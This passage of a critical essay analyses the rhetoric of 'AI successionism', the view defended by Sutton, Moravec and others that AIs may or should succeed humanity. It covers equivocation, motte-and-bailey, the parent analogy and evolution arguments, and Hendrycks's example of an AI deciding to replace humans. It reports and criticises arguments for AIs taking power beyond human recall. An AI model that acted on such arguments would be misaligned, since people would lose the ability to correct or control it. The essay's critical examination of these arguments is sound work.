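Sutton's conclusion contains an example, because "AI or augmented humans" joins two very different outcomes. The conclusion could be true even if it is unclear which one will happen. When a critic asks why people should hand the world to something that isn't human, Sutton can answer that the successors may well be human. Yet his own claim about power makes succession by augmented humans look temporary. If a machine without a brain attached became more intelligent than a woman with implants, power should pass from her to the machine. She could keep up by adding more and more hardware,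 but then nearly all of her thinking would happen outside her brain. The argument therefore supports succession by AI much better than the more reassuring succession by augmented humans.

Another way to blunt criticism is to go from predicting an outcome to approving of it. Price first encountered the views he later called cheerful apocalyptic in a message of Sutton's that someone had reposted on X. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which excerpts Price's essay, paraphrases Sutton as asking why an AI that became more intelligent than people, and so could become more powerful than them, shouldn't become more powerful. Sutton's exact words may have differed, but the paraphrased question starts with what might happen and leaves objectors to prove that it would be wrong.

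Critics don't need much philosophy to dispute the claim that intelligence gives someone a right to rule. A surgeon usually knows far more than her patients, but they still decide whether she operates, and people who do well in exams don't get extra votes. Power over other people needs some justification besides the ability to get it, such as their consent or a way to dismiss whoever abuses it. Price thinks the larger judgement behind such views is a version of "might makes right". That is a little unfair to Sutton, who appeals to intelligence, not force, but Sutton would still need to explain why intelligence gives a right to rule when strength doesn't.

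Mixing a forecast of succession with approval of it protects both from criticism. Sutton told Patel that he was trying to be realistic and to ask "how we should feel about it". A critic who finds the approval repugnant may be told that Sutton is only being realistic, and one who doubts the forecast may be told that thinking positively does no harm.

A defender of succession can answer the objection that everyone would be dead by widening the meaning of "humanity". Moravec called robots "humanity's best hope for a long-term future", which allows a defender to say that humanity would live on in them. This argument equivocates, using one word in two senses as if it had only one. The reasoning is that humanity ought to have a long future, that robots would give humanity one, and that people should therefore welcome robots. Most people accept the first step because they take "humanity" to mean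 people, but the second step is true only if "humanity" also includes what people have made. If the word means the same thing throughout, one of those steps becomes doubtful.

The meaning of "we" can widen in the same way. Sutton told Patel that people have tried for thousands of years to understand themselves and to make "ourselves think better". A person benefits directly from learning to think better, but not from an engineer building a separate mind that thinks better than she does. According to BetaKit, Sutton also told his Edmonton audience not to think of AI as "a new and alien thing", because philosophers have long sought to understand human intelligence. But work on an old question can still produce something new and dangerous. The ancient Greeks wondered what matter was made of, and physicists who pursued the question eventually built the atomic bomb.

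The comparison with parents is a reply to critics who want to keep control of powerful machines. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit quotes Sutton saying, "We don't treat our children as machines that must be controlled". This makes anyone who asks for an off switch sound like a bad parent. But Sutton goes on to say that we guide and teach children, which is most of what alignment researchers want to do with AIs.

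The comparison with raising children also fits awkwardly with Sutton's view of how children learn. He told Patel that infants learn by trying things and seeing what happens, without anyone telling them what to do, and that school is an exception that nobody should base a theory on. Patel replied by citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on skills such as seal hunting in the Arctic. A hunter has to copy his elders because he could not work out for himself every step of finding a seal and preparing it safely. Sutton agreed, but called this "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". If teaching is a small part of growing up, then raising AIs like children gives little assurance about how they will turn out. Sutton can say that surroundings and rewards shape them instead, but then whoever chooses those has much of the control he objects to.

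Speakers can also offer coexistence first and mention displacement later. Moravec did both when he hoped for "a comfortable retirement before we fade away". If a critic accuses him of wanting people gone, he can point to the retirement. Sutton made the two points at separate events. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, he told his Toronto audience that people and AIs could collaborate peacefully even when their goals differed, and that alignment need not be flawless, since humans also manage to reconcile different values. Sixteen days later in Shanghai, in the talk that used Moravec's words about displacing us from existence, he said, "I don't think we should fear succession." *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023), the source of that quotation, treats it as a scandal.

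The two talks are consistent if the peaceful period comes first and then ends. If so, people need to know when it ends and who decides. Assuring people of peace and only later mentioning that it will end is not lying, but they would want to know that from the start.

The biggest change of subject is to leave the human point of view. Sutton invited Patel to "step aside from being a human" and take "the point of view of the universe", from which the arrival of designed minds is a major transition. Anyone who then says that succession might be terrible for people seems small-minded. In the nineteenth century, however, Sidgwick used almost the same phrase to argue that one individual's good matters as much as any other's. From his point of view of the universe, a catastrophe that killed everyone now alive would be as bad as it looks from the human one.

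Sutton's version ranks stages of history by how interesting or important they are, which is a value judgment rather than a fact about the universe. Hendrycks quotes him as saying that superhuman AI will be "beyond humanity, beyond life, beyond good and bad". If it were beyond good and bad, nobody could correctly call it good, and neither pride nor horror would be justified.

### When the charge of motte-and-bailey is fair

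In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), an attack on postmodernist writers, the philosopher Nicholas Shackel called one way of exploiting such shifts a motte-and-bailey doctrine, after a type of medieval castle. The bailey is pleasant land that is hard to defend, and the motte is a tower that is easy to defend but where nobody wants to live. The land stands for a bold claim and the tower for a modest one. In a later explanation on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, Shackel describes the defenders retreating to the motte until the attackers give up, and then going back to the land.

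A philosophy blog post, *a motte and bailey ambiguity* (2016), adds that Shackel thinks the retreat works mostly by equivocation. The same word, such as "succession", names both claims, so the speaker seems to have said one thing all along. He can then use the equivocation to accuse critics of misrepresenting him, as *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms* observes of skilled pseudoscientists who switch between versions of a theory.

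Kulveit says that successionist arguments blunt criticism by moving between a modest claim and a bold one. The modest claim is that some form of succession may happen one day and may even be desirable. The bold claim is that the forms likely to happen if nobody prevents them are good. These claims are far apart. Kulveit allows that a much wiser humanity might decide, after long reflection, to hand over to a successor. But he thinks people now alive are nowhere near wise enough to do so, and that companies racing each other would not be making a decision on humanity's behalf.

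The charge is fair when the same speaker uses a bold claim and a modest one to support one conclusion. It isn't fair when someone only holds a bold view on one question and a modest view on another, or changes their mind. The charge fits Altman's essay on merging, because his case relies on a real merger to end the rivalry between species and on friendship with a chatbot to make merging sound easy. It fits Moravec's retirement passage only in part. He equivocates when he uses "our progeny", "ourselves in more potent form" and the comfortable retirement to argue that people needn't be alarmed. But he states openly that robots could displace us from existence, and he doesn't retreat from any of his claims.

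The motte-and-bailey charge is harder to establish against Sutton. He told Patel that people should think positively about succession because designed beings are a great new stage of the universe. When Patel pressed him about harmful successors, he retreated to the milder claims that people should try to make the future good and that change should be voluntary. A critic would also have to show that he went back to the bold claim when he was no longer being pressed. Price published Sutton's remark about extinction soon afterwards, but the order of publication doesn't show which conversation came first. The record so far shows that Sutton uses "succession" for different things, which is a fair criticism, but not that he does so as a strategy.

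Catching Altman in an equivocation doesn't refute the bold claims that de Garis and Faggella defend openly. So Shackel can't be right, in the case of successionism, that diagnosing a doctrine in this way is "invariably fatal" to it.

### In defence of the speakers

Someone who honestly doesn't know whether AIs or augmented humans will prevail ought to say "or". A doctor who says a rash is either an allergy or an infection is being careful, not evasive. But uncertainty is a weaker excuse for confident advice about how to feel. It makes sense to tell someone to open a letter that might contain a job offer or an eviction notice, but it would be odd to tell them to open it with pride.

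Some of the bluntest statements are conditional, such as Sutton's remark to Price about extinction. A critic can fairly dispute that the conclusion follows from the condition, but shouldn't repeat the conclusion without the condition.

Speakers can also reasonably leave things out depending on the audience. Nobody can settle the question of humanity's fate in the last sentence of a talk abstract, and a founder talking to investors has no duty to bring up Neanderthals. But an omission is no longer excusable when the audience would feel misled on hearing the rest.

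Critics merge the claims as well. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* calls Sutton's sentence about not fearing succession a "particularly egregious" example of collaborating with AI against humans. It describes the sentence as a proposal, although the sentence is about an emotion, and complains that instead of being shunned, Sutton got a partnership with Keen Technologies, a company trying to build highly autonomous AI. Its milder example of collaboration is specialists who earn a lot by automating other people's jobs. Both examples fit the paper's subject, disempowerment, but giving them one label can lead readers who are horrified by extinction to feel the same way about a programmer who automates payrolls. Someone defending Futurism's headline about industry figures "secretly hoping" for humanity's end can also retreat, when challenged, to the milder and true statement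 that some of them said they could accept it.

Another reply is that asking what should come after humans does not presuppose removing them. A reader who defended Faggella against Laine's essay argued that the worthy successor series is about whether humans need to be in charge, and does not assume that AIs will take their place. On this reading, the question is what sort of process should shape the future, for instance how democratic or centralised it should be. The reader also gave a good reason to keep asking, which is that human control might cause enormous suffering to AIs.

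The reply defends asking what should succeed humanity, just as the owners of a family firm can discuss who should run it after them without planning to die. It does not defend every answer, and Faggella himself says that a worthy successor might not keep people around. Because he says this openly, the charge of shifting ground doesn't apply to him, but a reader can't defend that part of his view by pointing out that the question is harmless.

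### Evolution, progress and goodness

Arguments that move from predicting succession to approving of it often rely on evolution. Hendrycks, discussing Page, Schmidhuber and Sutton together, says that many such thinkers "seem to be conflating evolution with progress and goodness". They infer that if evolution is heading toward an outcome, people should welcome it.

Hendrycks replies that natural selection favours whatever spreads, good or bad. It gave people an appetite for sugar and fat that makes them ill when food is plentiful, and a preference for their own kin that contributes to racism. He doesn't think it would be good for AIs either. Animals have evolved claws, shells and toxins in arms races that cause suffering and often leave a species no better off than its ancestors. Generosity is hard to sustain because individuals who exploit the generous do better. AIs that evolved in the same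 way might be stuck in permanent conflict, so people who love them as humanity's heirs also have a reason to restrain evolution.

He also argues that, even by the standards of people with cosmic ambitions, each year of delay in AI would lose at worst a few galaxies that could have been colonised, which is negligible compared with the chance that haste would ruin the whole future.

Sutton's reply to the main charge is that he isn't praising natural selection, because in his history of the universe design takes over from replication. He welcomes the change partly because people would understand intelligence. But selection doesn't stop when design begins. Hendrycks argues that it needs only variation, some retention of traits from one generation to the next, and differences in how well the variants spread. Engineers supply the variation when they design AIs, and companies copy the designs that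 succeed. The AIs that fill the world could then be those that spread best, whatever their designers hoped for.

In the passage that Hendrycks quotes, Schmidhuber says it is okay that humans won't remain the crown of creation, because there is still beauty in being a tiny part of "a much grander scheme". He may be offering consolation rather than arguing that the scheme is good. A dying man can find the stars beautiful without thinking that his death is good. But Schmidhuber also describes the scheme as leading the universe towards higher complexity, which is hard to read as neutral.

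A successionist could also say that intelligence brings moral progress even if evolution doesn't. In Prague, Sutton expected more intelligent agents to be more objective than people. Hendrycks thinks this would keep people safe only if three assumptions held:

- moral claims can be true, and reason can discover which ones are;
- the true ones are good for humans when AIs apply them;
- AIs that know the truth about morality will act on it.

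He gives the example of an AI that concludes utilitarianism is correct. It might decide that humans take up too much space and energy, and that replacing them with AIs would produce more pleasure. A successionist could accept this and say that humans should be replaced if morality requires it, but could then no longer tell people that they will be safe because the AIs will be wise.

Hendrycks thinks competition will push companies and armies to hand more and more decisions to AIs. His remedies include designing AIs' motivations carefully, constraining what they can do and building institutions that reward cooperation. These would work only if enough competitors accepted them, and Sutton starts from the premise that humanity cannot act together. The two men disagree less about what happens without coordination than about whether it is possible, which is a political question that a theory of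 evolution does little to answer.

### Why the ideas might spread

Kulveit asks why people would adopt successionist ideas and largely sets aside whether the ideas are true. He starts with what makes people who build AI uncomfortable. They know the arguments that it is dangerous, and they want to think of themselves as good. They also expect to become obsolete, dread a catastrophe, want to be on the winning side, and have learned from the last few centuries that technology usually makes life better. A story will relieve all this discomfort if it makes the builder a hero, puts him on the right side of history and promises a good future.

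Successionism is one such story, and Kulveit doesn't claim it is the most common. Others are that the risk is small, or that it is better for the good guys to build AI first. He thinks people assemble successionism from existing ideas, including contempt for humanity, concern for the rights of AIs, belief in destiny and admiration for power. He adds that chatbots now spread gentler versions, with talk of partnership between humans and AI.

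If he is right, blurring the claims is useful even if no speaker intends it. Thinking of AIs as children eases guilt, expecting to merge with them eases the sadness of becoming obsolete, and believing that succession is inevitable makes resistance seem pointless. A precise claim could have only one of these effects. Someone who believed only in violent replacement would get very little comfort from it.

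Richard Ngo, the former OpenAI researcher who appeared on Faggella's podcast, replied under Kulveit's essay. He agreed that such forces are powerful, but thought it bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments. He said someone could write much the same essay about AI safety, and described Kulveit's approach as a new weapon in the dispute. Kulveit answered that readers find the theory hard to follow without an example. He accepted that he could have used several, and said he had notes on similar worries about the ideas of people who expect doom.

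Ngo's complaint is serious, because a psychological explanation can deflect an argument as effectively as any of the moves above. If a successionist gives a reason and a critic replies that the successionist only wants to feel like a hero, the critic has not answered the reason. Kulveit does offer some direct counter-arguments in an appendix, including that most people want their own children to inherit the future, which makes the parent comparison an argument against succession.

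The explanation also fits some people better than others. Moravec came to his views in the 1980s, when nobody was close to building a human-level machine, so guilt about an approaching disaster can hardly have produced them. Kulveit thinks the discomfort grows as advanced AI gets nearer and is strongest among people socially close to those building it. If so, a survey should find successionism more common in the leading companies than in university departments doing similar work, and more common now than a few years ago. If it were equally common everywhere, plain curiosity about the future of intelligence would be a better explanation.

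### One statement rewritten as four

A speaker can avoid most of these problems by saying which claim he means. For example, Sutton wrote in his Los Angeles abstract that AI is the inevitable next step in the development of the universe and that people should embrace it. Each row below turns this statement into a claim that someone could dispute. Sutton has not made any of these claims in these words.

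| Claim | A precise version | The objection it would face |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Within a few centuries AIs will run the world and no biological humans will be alive. That would be good even if most people now living would vote against it. | Nobody has the right to decide this for people who refuse. AIs could have nearly all of the solar system and still leave people the Earth. |
| Merger | Anyone who wishes will be able to join her mind to a machine, and the people who do so will run the world. Those who decline will keep their land, incomes and legal rights. | Once the merged are thousands of times more capable, nobody will be able to make them honour the guarantee. It is also uncertain whether the person who joins survives. |
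| Descendant framing | People should care about AIs as they care about their children and take pride in what AIs achieve, while human families go on as before. | A company that trains an AI as a product and soon retires it is not much like a parent. Even good parents don't hand a child power over everybody else. |
| Ceded control | Billions of people will live in comfort while AIs make all the major decisions, and people will have no way to take power back. They should accept this because human governments do worse. | There is no evidence yet that AIs would govern better. If they governed badly, nobody could remove them. |

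Sutton's four-part argument supports the forecast that AIs will make the major decisions, and perhaps that nobody will be able to take power back. It gives no reason to expect the comfort or to accept the arrangement. The claim in every other row needs its own evidence about what AIs will be like or its own argument about what people owe one another.

None of the objections in the table apply to the original sentence, because it makes none of the claims. If a speaker who has said only that people should embrace succession is asked how he would protect those who refuse implants, he can say that he was thinking of AIs as our children. If he is asked why anyone would give a child power that its parents could never take back, he can say that he expects people to join the machines.
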